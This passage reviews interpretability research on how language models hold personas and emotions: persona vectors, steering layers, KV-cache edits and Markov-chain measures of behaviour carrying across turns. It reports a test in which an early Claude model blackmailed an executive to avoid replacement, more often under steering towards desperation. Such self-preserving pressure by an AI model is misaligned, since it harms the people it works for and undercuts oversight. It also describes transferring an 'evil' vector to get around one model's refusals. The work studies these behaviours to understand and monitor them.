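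That last result seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who found that overwriting one position at one layer was enough. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where overwriting worked best, while Shih and colleagues chose one where the oversized vector worked well. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and layer per model in this comparison, so their result doesn't show that function vectors are always unnatural.

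In a further test on four tasks, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Early subtraction removed the effect, which suggests that the layers in between had not turned the added vector into a separate task state that could survive the subtraction.

They also showed that editing a state a model actually uses changes what it does next. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current position after each one. They then edited the activations behind one written position without changing the text. In 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the rules of the game, the model applied the next move to the edited position. Random edits of the same kind had this effect in about 2% of cases. The test is hard to repeat for the modes that matter most in conversation, such as personas, because no known rule determines what must follow from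 a persona.

### Finding the direction of a trait

Sycophancy is a matter of degree, with no right answer to score, so researchers need another way to find its direction. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, contrast replies that show a trait with replies that suppress it. Later studies have followed their method closely.

It starts from a description of the trait in plain words. A language model turns this into pairs of system prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. For empathy, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, give a pair in which one prompt asks for compassion and the other for detachment and nothing but facts. The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers drop replies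 that failed to do what the prompt asked. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, then over the replies, and subtract:

v = mean of *h* over replies that show the trait − mean of *h* over replies that suppress it

Here *h* is a reply's average activation at one layer, so each layer has its own *v*. Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so what the activations contain about friends and jobs largely cancels. The recipe doesn't seem to depend much on which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) used several models to write them and found only modest differences in how well the resulting vectors steered Llama-3-8B.

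Chen and colleagues extracted seven such directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. According to Beckmann and Butlin, steering confirmed that the directions causally affect what the models do, since adding them induced the misaligned behaviour seen after narrow fine-tuning and subtracting them suppressed it.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) is the most extensive check so far. It applied the recipe to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A trait counted as steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points with it. Of the general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, 16 of 19 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Another seven were already strong in that model without steering, and four did not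 respond to it. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models, which left little room to raise them. So steering may fail to strengthen a trait because the trait is already part of the model's default character.

One weakness is that gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge, so it graded its own replies. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini as a judge of three traits in a third model and found similar trends, but they did not check the other fifty traits.

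### Reading the direction before the reply

Steering shows that a direction can cause a trait. For monitoring a conversation, it would also be useful to know whether the direction predicts the trait before the model starts its reply. The natural measure is the projection, which is the dot product that a simple probe computes, taken at the last token before the reply and divided by the length of *v*.

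Karny and colleagues calculated this in Llama-3.2-3B at the last token of the system prompt. For each of eight traits, they had Claude write 25 system prompts, five at each level from 1 to 5. The requested level accounted for 73–90% of the variation in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. The figure was 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

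These figures compare the projection with what the prompt requested, not with what the model went on to say. They show that the projection reflects an instruction before the reply begins, but the model can still fail to follow that instruction. The researchers also picked the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts, which inflates the reported fit. Shorter prompts gave more extreme projections than longer ones with equivalent content, so an unadjusted projection partly reflects how the prompt was written.

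Li and colleagues' work on removing personas by training provides better evidence that the state before a reply matters. They trained six models so that, when a prompt requested an unwanted persona, the activations just before the reply moved away from that persona's direction and towards the activations behind a desirable answer to the same question. This suppressed all five personas they tried, and the replies stayed coherent. However, training changes the weights, so it may have altered more than that state.

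*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors averaged over the reply steer better than vectors taken from the last token of the prompt. But activations at that last token indicated more clearly which layer to steer. Steering tended to work at layers where the differences between eliciting and suppressing prompts pointed the same way at that token.

### Why steering works in the middle layers

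The effect of adding a direction depends heavily on the layer where it is added. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the best layers for steering seven behaviours were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Function vectors worked well about a third of the way through and had almost no effect in late layers. Beckmann and Butlin cite other studies in which persona steering is strongest in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect near the end.

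The reason has to do with how a network produces words. After the last layer, it gives each possible next token *w* a score by multiplying the final activations by a fixed vector *u* for that token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding *v* at that point changes the score to

u·(h + v) = u·h + u·v

The second term is the same whatever the conversation is about. A pirate vector added there could make "Arr" and "treasure" more likely by a fixed amount in every sentence, but it couldn't turn an explanation of tax law into one a pirate would give. The network needs further layers to combine the persona with the subject. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at a middle layer so that half the network can still act on the change.

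Todd and colleagues argue that the later layers do part of the computation. If a vector *v* turned words into their opposites simply by shifting their representations, then big + v = small and small + v = big. Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so the vector would have to be zero. But a single antonym vector does work in both directions, so it must cause later layers to look up the opposite, and it has no effect if it is added after those layers.

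Steering may fail at late layers partly because the push is the wrong strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered two models along features, which are directions that an auxiliary network had found without anyone choosing a trait first. At 92% of the smaller model's depth, steering failed completely. The researchers scaled the push to the size of the activations, which were about 2.5 times as large there as two layers earlier. The push was therefore also about 2.5 times as strong, and the text became incoherent. At 86% of the larger model's depth, most features needed a stronger push than any the researchers tested. A fair comparison between layers would have to adjust the strength at each one.

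Even so, the pattern suggests that a mode takes effect partway through the computation of each token, after the network has gathered information from the context and before it selects the next word. Beckmann and Butlin describe persona directions as early switches that determine which of many possible lines of processing the network follows. "Early" refers to depth in the network, not time in the conversation. Every token passes through all the layers, so a mode that acts in the middle layers could be set afresh at each token.

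### How far one direction carries

A persona vector is an average over many questions, and the average can hide variation. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted directions for 388 traits by having a model answer as characters who rank high or low on each. Directions for the same trait taken from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. The directions clearly capture the trait, but they also capture a good deal that is specific to the characters used.

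For some traits, the direction also changes from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues found that the more it changed, the less well the best available steering worked (a correlation of −0.46). Sycophancy may also be more than one trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and that probes trained within one cluster transferred well inside it but poorly to the other. Deception datasets showed no such split. The study used two small Llama models, and sycophancy probes might behave differently in larger ones, but the result is a reason to test any sycophancy probe on kinds of flattery that were not in its training data.

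Directions transfer well between versions of the same model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from successive training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished assistant. This supports the idea that later training selects a character from those the network has already learned. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Quite different vectors can therefore steer the same trait, so finding one that works does not show that it is the only direction for that trait.

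Zeng and colleagues used this kind of transfer because the original gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil replies needed to extract a vector. They extracted the vector from a fine-tuned version instead and added it to the original model. This induced the trait, although the model still sometimes refused in its written reasoning.

Directions are harder to transfer between unrelated models. Each model has its own coordinates, so a vector from one can't be used directly in another, and researchers first have to learn a map between them. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), emotion directions from one model steered another after such a mapping, even where the unmapped directions were nearly at right angles. A map fitted to 3,000 generic images was enough. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected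 Representations* (2026) proposes rebuilding a direction in a new model from that model's activations on a shared set of anchors, without any examples of the behaviour from that model.

A trait also describes much less than a whole character. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the work on the Assistant Axis needed four directions to account for 70% of the variation among 275 characters in Gemma 2 27B, and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Characters are not simply sums of traits, since building them by adding trait vectors works only some of the time. Zeng and colleagues added vectors for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B and found that two steerable traits could ruin each other's effects. Combining function vectors is just as unreliable. Todd and colleagues combined three of them to make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, and it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 32%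 when it had ten examples. The same method succeeded 6% of the time at translating the last word into French.

It is also unclear whether modes are discrete. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that activation space contains regions that a model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. They cite a study in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and models fine-tuned on extreme sports became misaligned in highly correlated directions. We would expect this if both had settled into the same region, but also if both had moved along a single direction with no boundaries. Karny and colleagues found a roughly linear relation for several traits, which looks more like continuous variation than discrete modes, though their prompts asked for intermediate levels that a model might not otherwise produce.

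None of these experiments tests whether a direction stays active between turns. The recipe for persona vectors averages activations over the tokens of a reply, so it leaves out those from when the model reads the user's next message. When researchers steer, they usually add the vector at every token, so the mode never has to persist without it. A better test would be to steer one reply, stop steering, and examine the next. The steered reply would still be in the context, so the researcher would also need to determine whether the model was continuing from its earlier activations or just from the words.

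## How a mode reaches later turns

If researchers steer a model into a pirate voice for one reply and then stop steering, the next reply may still sound like a pirate. One explanation is fresh inference, in which the model infers the persona again from clues in the transcript, such as "Arr" and a joke about rum. Another is retrieval. While processing the earlier reply, the model computed activations that represent a pirate, and the key-value cache kept a record of them. Attention retrieves that record when the new reply begins, so the model doesn't have to infer the persona again. The third is imitation, in which the model copies features of its earlier reply, such as the opening word or the exclamation marks, without representing a pirate.

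All of these would produce carryover, so the transition counts that Simhi and colleagues use don't distinguish them. But attempts to end the mode should have different effects under each. If the user explains that the pirate talk was a joke, the explanation should weigh against the persona under fresh inference, while under retrieval the model could still get the persona from its old replies. Under imitation, rewriting the old replies in plain English should end the mode even if the request for a pirate stays in the context.

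### Why ordinary conversations cannot settle it

Fresh inference seems to depend on the text, and retrieval on the cache. In normal use, however, the text and the cache contain the same information, because the transcript and the weights determine the cache. Two conversations with the same text therefore have practically the same cache, so observing normal use can't reveal a case where the text indicates one persona and the cache another.

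Fresh inference also has to go through the cache, because a later token has no other access to earlier words. An early-layer entry at the word "rum" may hold little more than the word's meaning, while a middle-layer entry at the same position can already reflect an inference from the text so far that a pirate is speaking. In fresh inference, the network reads the simpler entries and infers the speaker while producing the new reply, whereas in retrieval it reads the inference it stored earlier. A network could easily do both.

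To separate them, researchers have to hold the words fixed and change the stored entries. This is easy to do because the cache is just numbers. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, to steer the tokens that follow. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changed only the values. In both models it tested, editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them. Ordinary steering also tends to work best in roughly those layers.

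### Editing a finished conversation

Beckmann and Butlin applied this kind of edit to a persona. They started from a conversation in which the user gradually leads the model to dwell on its own experience until it claims to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this sort of character Aura. The conversation comes from research on the Assistant Axis, the main direction along which a model's characters differ. Teachers and librarians are at one end, close to the default Assistant, and ghosts and nomads are at the other. Aura is far from the Assistant end.

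Researchers loaded the finished conversation into Qwen 3 32B, which filled the cache, and then shifted the cached entries along the axis by about 15%, only at layers 32 to 47 and only for the model's own replies. The text of the conversation stayed the same. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited cache.

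They also asked twelve other questions, about inner experience, the morality of AI, and safety, and collected ten answers to each. A language model scored the answers from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, and the answers to all twelve questions shifted. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the model reconstructs its persona at least partly by attending to the persona activations of its earlier replies.

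This is the most direct evidence for retrieval, because a model that relied only on the words should have gone on answering as Aura. But it shows only that stored persona activations can decide the next persona, not that they normally do. The edit contradicted the text at a strength the researchers chose, and a strong enough edit might override an inference that would otherwise have decided the persona. The score of 2.1 is also hard to interpret, because what was left of Aura could have come from the words, the user's messages, the unedited layers, or an edit that was too weak. The results cover one model, one conversation and one axis, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary.

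### What happens while the user is speaking

In a companion experiment, Beckmann and Butlin measured the model's activations along the same axis throughout the conversation, including during the user's messages. They compared an ordinary run with one in which they capped the model's drift by pushing its activations back towards the Assistant end whenever they fell below a threshold. They applied the cap only while the model was generating. During replies, the capped model's activations stayed near the Assistant end, while the uncapped model's moved steadily away. On the user's tokens, the two runs were almost identical.

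They infer that the network uses the Assistant Axis to represent the user while it reads the user's words, and that the model's own persona is active only while it produces a reply. The persona would then disappear and return with every turn. This inference may be too strong, because the network could represent whoever is not speaking along a different direction. A much larger study of emotions, published by Anthropic in April 2026, gives some reason to think that it does.

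In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave them one direction per emotion, which they mostly read at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

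These directions affect what the model does. In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time. Mild steering towards desperation raised this to 72%, and equally mild steering towards calm reduced it to zero. So if the model had a lasting emotional state that shaped its behaviour, these directions would be a reasonable place to look for it.

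### Emotions that follow the current text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mainly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The directions follow the character's emotions during the story and may return to Claude's own at the end.

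One test used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user has ignored chest pains and is sure they are nothing to worry about. The researchers read the directions at the end of the user's message, at the colon after the word "Assistant" before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The readings at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. In every case the "loving" direction rose sharply between the user's last token and the colon. The network therefore seems to prepare the tone of its reply in the last few tokens before the reply begins.

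They also looked for a probe that would read a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment. This required dialogues in which a speaker's words did not always match the emotion. They described a speaker's emotional state at the start and then had the speaker express it, hide it, talk about a neutral subject, write a story or discuss other people. They trained a classifier to pick the right emotion out of 15, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues held back from training, it was right 71% of the time when the speaker expressed the emotion, 76% when the speaker hid it, and 39% when the speaker talked about a neutral subject.

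The researchers doubted that this showed a persistent emotional state. When they ran the classifier's directions over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very weak, and the passages with the highest readings had little to do with emotion. They suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They suggest that if a lasting state exists, the network either represents it in a form that simple probes can't detect or leaves it implicit in the stored keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

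That judgement is reasonable, but the check with ordinary documents is not conclusive. Such documents rarely say how a speaker feels and then have the speaker talk about something else, so a real detector of unexpressed emotion might find little to detect. Passages with the highest readings can also mislead. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) extracted the same 171 directions from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. At least 52% of them peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, even though the directions as a set were clearly meaningful.

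### Where emotional context does carry forward

Some results in the emotion study are less local, with earlier context still affecting how the model represents later words that are neutral in themselves. In one test, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been going really well or has been really hard lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In early layers, the difference between the versions almost disappears once the wording becomes identical. In late layers, activation along the "happy" direction stays slightly higher in the good version throughout the description of the party, and the difference grows again at the colon before the reply.

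Another test resembles retrieval more closely. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When that sentence referred to a calm friend as "her", for instance, the reading for calm started low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" doesn't indicate calm, so the network must have obtained that information from earlier text.

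The researchers also trained separate probes on dialogues for the emotion of whoever is speaking and the emotion of the other party. The two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular. Neither was specific to the user or the Assistant, since the same "present speaker" directions worked for both, and for characters with invented names. So while the model reads a user's message, it may represent the Assistant's emotion along a direction that a present-speaker probe would not detect. The same could be true of personas. The Assistant Axis is a present-speaker measure because it comes from activations during replies. Even if its reading on the user's tokens does not vary with the model's persona, the network may still represent that persona. A simple way to check would be to run a probe for the other party's persona on the user's tokens.

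### A representation that lapses and comes back

The cache-editing experiment suggests that something about the persona lasts from one reply to the next, and the emotion study mostly finds representations that come and go with the text. These fit together if the active representation lapses while the stored record remains. In the pirate example, this would happen as follows:

1. While the model writes its first pirate reply, the middle layers represent the pirate, and the keys and values stored at those positions reflect it.
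2. The user asks about tax. The network processes these words mainly as the user's, and the reading along the pirate direction falls.
3. At the tokens that open the next reply, the network has to predict what the Assistant will say. Its queries match keys from the Assistant's earlier replies, and attention adds the corresponding values to the current activations.
4. The pirate direction becomes active again, in time for the remaining layers to choose words that a pirate would use about tax.

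Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest that an Assistant with a consistent emotional tone may be activating similar emotion concepts again at each step, perhaps by querying earlier context. They did not edit the cache, however, so retrieval is their interpretation of the readings. The two studies also measured different things in different models. Emotions should change more within a conversation than characters do, since a cheerful pirate can become angry and still be a pirate. The locality of emotions is therefore only indirect evidence about personas.

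In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that an active representation need not persist much, even within a reply. At every token, they pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B towards a chosen persona at layer 24 or 28 of 32. They then measured the change from each pushed state to the next token's state before its own push. With their stronger method, this change was almost the same size as the push (a ratio of 0.98 to 1.00) and pointed almost directly away from the persona, so each new token started about where it would have started if the previous one had not been pushed.

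The architecture explains much of this. The network computes each token's activations from the bottom layer up, so a push at layer 28 can affect the next token only through the cached entries in the few layers above it, or by changing which word the model picks. A push in the middle layers would change many more cached entries. Sun and colleagues did not test a middle-layer push, but they cite work by Kang and colleagues in which steered activations entered the cache and disrupted later turns of a dialogue.

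This picture is also consistent with the finding that probes still detect a mode many turns later. *Don't Ask* (2026) instructed eight models to be at one extreme or the other of four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated the two extremes in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and 31 of the differences were statistically significant. We would see this result whether the network restores the state at every reply or the state never lapses.

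### Same words, different cache

Other work on open models also supports retrieval, although none of it repeats the Aura experiment exactly. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) controlled the text most strictly. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a fixed first message and a fixed reply, and steered the middle third of the network towards a concept, such as death or programming, while the model computed the cache for those two turns. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text before the answer was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

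With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might read its own earlier states, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. Injecting random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

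The experiment used a single concept and a question about it, so it does not show that a persona would come back by itself. It does show that a cache can carry specific information that is absent from the text and may barely affect the output. Even with the plain question, signs of the injection appeared in the later layers, then faded in the last two or three. The effect also appeared in two larger models, but the explanatory document, which helped both Qwen models, lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds that steering effects can last in the cache even when the model cannot recognise them as such. This hardly matters for persona persistence, because a stored persona could influence a reply even if the model could not report it.

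Sun and colleagues used two full personas: Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency-room veteran, and Priya, an anxious recent graduate of a coding bootcamp. Both answered a user whose sourdough starter had died. As the model answered under the nurse's system prompt, the researchers replaced its cached entries with entries from a run under Priya's. In the main experiment, these entries came from a reply generated separately under Priya's prompt, so they also encoded her wording. As a control, the researchers ran both prompts over the same reply tokens and swapped the entries computed on those tokens.

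They measured how much closer the activations at layer 28 were to Priya's average than to the nurse's. This difference can be at most 7.2, the distance between the two averages, and it is negative when the activations are closer to the nurse's average.

| Layers replaced | Shift, Priya's own reply | Shift, identical reply tokens | Priya's typical phrases per 100 words, identical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
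| 1–8 | −1.38 | −1.09 | 0.0 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | +3.60 | 10.7 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | +2.42 | 9.2 |
| All | +3.96 | +2.83 | 3.3 |

Replacing the middle layers moved the internal state nearly as far when the reply tokens were identical as when they differed, so Priya's earlier words can't account for most of that shift. Replacing the early layers had no such effect, as expected if they mostly represent the meanings of individual words. Replacing the late layers moved the internal state but made the text highly repetitive, so a probe can detect a persona even when the output is badly degraded.

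The control equalised the reply but not the system prompts, so the transplanted entries may have carried Priya's instructions as well as a representation of her character. Her typical phrases were mostly hesitations and apologies, like "um" and "oh no", so broken text could be scored as Priya's. Sun and colleagues therefore rely on the internal measure and do not claim to have controlled the persona's behaviour. The experiment covers one pair of personas and one question, with 50-token replies and no second turn.

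The emotion study has also had a partial replication. Hollowell found much the same arrangement of emotions in Gemma. The main axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. But Hollowell used a base model, which has not had the training that produces an Assistant, and did not test whether the representations are local. The evidence that they are local still comes from one model, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot inspect its activations.

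### Taking away the model's own replies

Testing for imitation requires a different experiment, one that changes the replies themselves. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit. They kept the users' messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set chosen to test whether length mattered, it rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. The content of the old replies, rather than their length, had therefore lowered performance.

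The harm was concentrated in a few replies. The researchers took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the same task all at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome, but most replacements changed nothing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that models often do about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing those replies from conversations about mathematics can recover some of the lost performance.

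These studies measure success at tasks, where the user's messages usually contain most of what the model needs. But if a model starts talking like a pirate without being asked, its own replies may be the only part of the conversation that contains the persona. Replacing a reply also removes both its words and its cached activations. The improvement shows that earlier replies matter, but it could occur because the model stops imitating them, stops retrieving information from them, or stops drawing a mistaken inference from them.

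Rewriting the replies would separate these explanations better than deleting them. A researcher could keep the pirate's character but change the form, for example by turning short jokes full of "Arr" into long, grammatical passages from a ship's log. A model that copies surface features should write long, grammatical answers with little of the pirate's character, while one that infers or retrieves the persona should still answer in character as a pirate.

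### An experiment that would separate retrieval from inference

To find out how much a model normally relies on the stored persona, a researcher would have to remove it without putting a competing one in its place. The transcript would stay as it is. At the positions of the earlier replies, the researcher would set each stored entry's component along the persona direction to the value it has in a matched conversation without the persona, and leave everything else in the entry alone. If *S* is the persona score of the next reply, then

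share due to retrieval = (S_intact − S_removed) / (S_intact − S_never)

where S_never comes from the conversation that never contained the persona. A share near 1 would mean that the mode ends when the stored persona goes, although every pirate word is still there to read. A share near 0 would mean that the model recovers the persona from the words. The Aura scores can't simply go into this formula. If S_never were 0, they would give a share of 62%, but the edit was a shift of a chosen size, and a larger shift might have given a larger share.

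Removal also has a weakness. A character is spread over many directions, so the edit may miss part of it, and if the model still answered as a pirate, that would not prove it had inferred the persona afresh. The reverse experiment avoids this problem by adding the persona instead. The researcher would take a bland exchange about the weather, steer the model towards the pirate only while it computes the cache for its own reply, then stop steering and ask about tax. This is the procedure of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, with a persona in place of a concept. The transcript would contain no pirate talk to copy or to infer a persona from, so if the model answered as a pirate, the persona could have come only from the cache.

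Both experiments would need random edits of the same size as a control, and edits at the user's tokens to check whether the effect is specific to the model's own replies. They should also use several final questions, because research on persona drift has found that the user's latest message helps determine where the reply falls along the axis. All of this is possible now with open models, but it is harder to choose a persona whose direction captures enough of the character for removing that direction to be a meaningful test.

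## Measuring whether one turn's behaviour carries into the next

Experiments that edit the cache need access to a model's activations. Carryover is easier to study because it concerns only behaviour, such as whether a refusal in one turn makes a refusal in the next more likely. The most systematic attempt to measure it is by Simhi and colleagues, whose measure, a sum of two probabilities, was described earlier.

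They assembled conversations from existing test questions. Two sets of trivia questions tested hallucination, which they defined to include any wrong answer. Two sets of mostly harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, tested refusal. In the sycophancy test, the user suggested an answer to a trivia question and asked whether the model agreed. In one version, the user claimed to be an expert but was wrong, so agreeing was sycophantic. In the other, the user was right but said they were usually wrong, so going along with their self-doubt and rejecting the answer was sycophantic.

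For each dataset, the researchers generated 100 conversations of 20 turns with each of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A text search marked the behaviour as present or absent in each reply. The search was crude, since it counted any reply containing "cannot" or "do not" as a refusal, and a helpful answer may also contain these words. In a manual check of 900 replies, the search had misclassified 6.5%. Random mistakes of this kind would weaken a measured link between turns rather than create one.

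### A Markov chain with two states

A Markov chain describes a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here the states are "present" and "absent", according to whether a turn shows the behaviour. Counting how often each state is followed by itself or by the other gives four probabilities, which form a two-by-two transition matrix. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of staying in each state. Their sum, the trace, is the measure described earlier, and it equals 1 when the previous turn makes no difference.

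Averaged over the three models, the trace was 1.12 and 1.13 for the two hallucination datasets and 1.57 and 1.59 for the two refusal datasets. For sycophancy, it was 1.33 when the user was right but doubtful and 1.14 when the user was wrong but confident. The mean over all six datasets was 1.31.

Because P(absent | absent) = 1 − P(present | absent), subtracting 1 from the trace gives

λ = trace − 1 = P(present | present) − P(present | absent)

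In a chain with two states, λ, the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, is the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it minus its probability after a turn that didn't. After *k* turns, this difference shrinks to λ^k.

On SORRY-Bench, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time and followed an answer 33% of the time. The difference, 0.57, is λ. Under the chain, a model that has just refused has a 90% chance of refusing on the next turn, 84% on the turn after that, and 78% on the fifth. For a model that has just answered, the chances are 33%, 52% and 72%. By the fifth turn the difference is 0.57⁵, or about 6 percentage points, and both chances are close to the chain's long-run refusal rate of 77%. For hallucination, λ is about 0.12, so a wrong answer makes another wrong answer 12 points more likely on the next turn and only 1.4 points more likely on the one after.

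The method needs no access to a model's internals, so Simhi and colleagues also applied it to two closed models. The traces for hallucination were 1.14 and 1.02 in GPT-5, and 1.10 and 1.04 in Claude Opus 4.5. The traces for sycophancy were 1.23 and 1.05 in GPT-5, and 1.40 and 0.99 in Claude Opus 4.5. The team left out refusal, which had the largest effect in open models, because the providers' own filters can intercept harmful requests before the model answers.

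The calculation of decay assumes that only the last turn matters. To test this, Simhi and colleagues fitted higher-order chains, in which the next state can depend on several earlier ones. For two turns back, they computed

Δ₂ = P(present | present in both of the last two turns) − P(present | present in the last turn, absent in the one before)

In a true first-order chain this is zero. In their data it was much smaller than the effect of the last turn but still positive, and the equivalent for three turns back was also positive. If the history causes these differences, its influence lasts longer than powers of λ suggest, and the figure of 6% after five turns is too low. A chain that records only whether a behaviour is present in each reply would also miss a persona that changes slightly at every turn.

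### The angle between two kinds of reply

Simhi and colleagues also looked for a counterpart of the trace inside the open models. They recorded the activations at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the network, and averaged them separately for replies with and without the behaviour. They then measured the angle between the two averages, *h₊* and *h₋*:

cos θ = (h₊·h₋) / (|h₊||h₋|)

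The angle was 34° to 67° for refusal, 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rankings by angle and by trace had a correlation of 0.78. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations rotated on average only 77% of the way across the angle. The researchers describe this as a geometric trap, in which the distance between the two states helps keep the model in its current state.

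The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it looks. The points cluster by behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both, so much of the correlation could come from differences between the three behaviours. Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, which would make their first tokens easy to distinguish whether or not refusals persist. Hallucinations would be harder to distinguish because a wrong name looks much more like a right one.

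The same researchers also shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated, and the results are harder to reconcile with a trap. The angles hardly changed. Llama's angle on SORRY-Bench went from 67° to 69°, but the average trace on that dataset fell from 1.57 to 1.09. A wide angle alone therefore doesn't keep a model in its previous state.

Averaging a behaviour's activations over whole conversations also risks combining activations that play different roles early and late in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model along a direction that, in an empty context, made it more likely to treat statements as factual. After a conversation about chakras, the same steering had the opposite effect.

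### Similar questions or a shared history

The fall in the trace also raises doubts about the trace itself, because the main experiment placed similar questions next to each other, and these could produce similar replies without any carryover. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a dataset contains long stretches of requests that a model refuses 90% of the time and equally long stretches that it refuses 10% of the time, and that earlier replies have no influence. A refusal then indicates that the conversation is probably in a stretch of dangerous requests. The chance that another refusal follows is

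(0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

The chance of an answer after an answer is also 0.82, so the trace is 1.64, higher than any average in the study. Higher-order chains can't expose the problem. In this example the model refuses 89% of the time after two refusals and 50% after an answer and then a refusal, because two refusals are better evidence about the stretch than one.

Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant experiments. One was the shuffling experiment. In the other, they found questions that Llama-3.1-8B had received both after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it, and compared its answers. The last column below is the sum of the two probabilities they report for each dataset.

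| Dataset | Trace, similar questions in sequence | Trace, shuffled | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (hallucination) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA (hallucination) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench (refusal) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusal) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| User right but doubtful (sycophancy) | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| User wrong but confident (sycophancy) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

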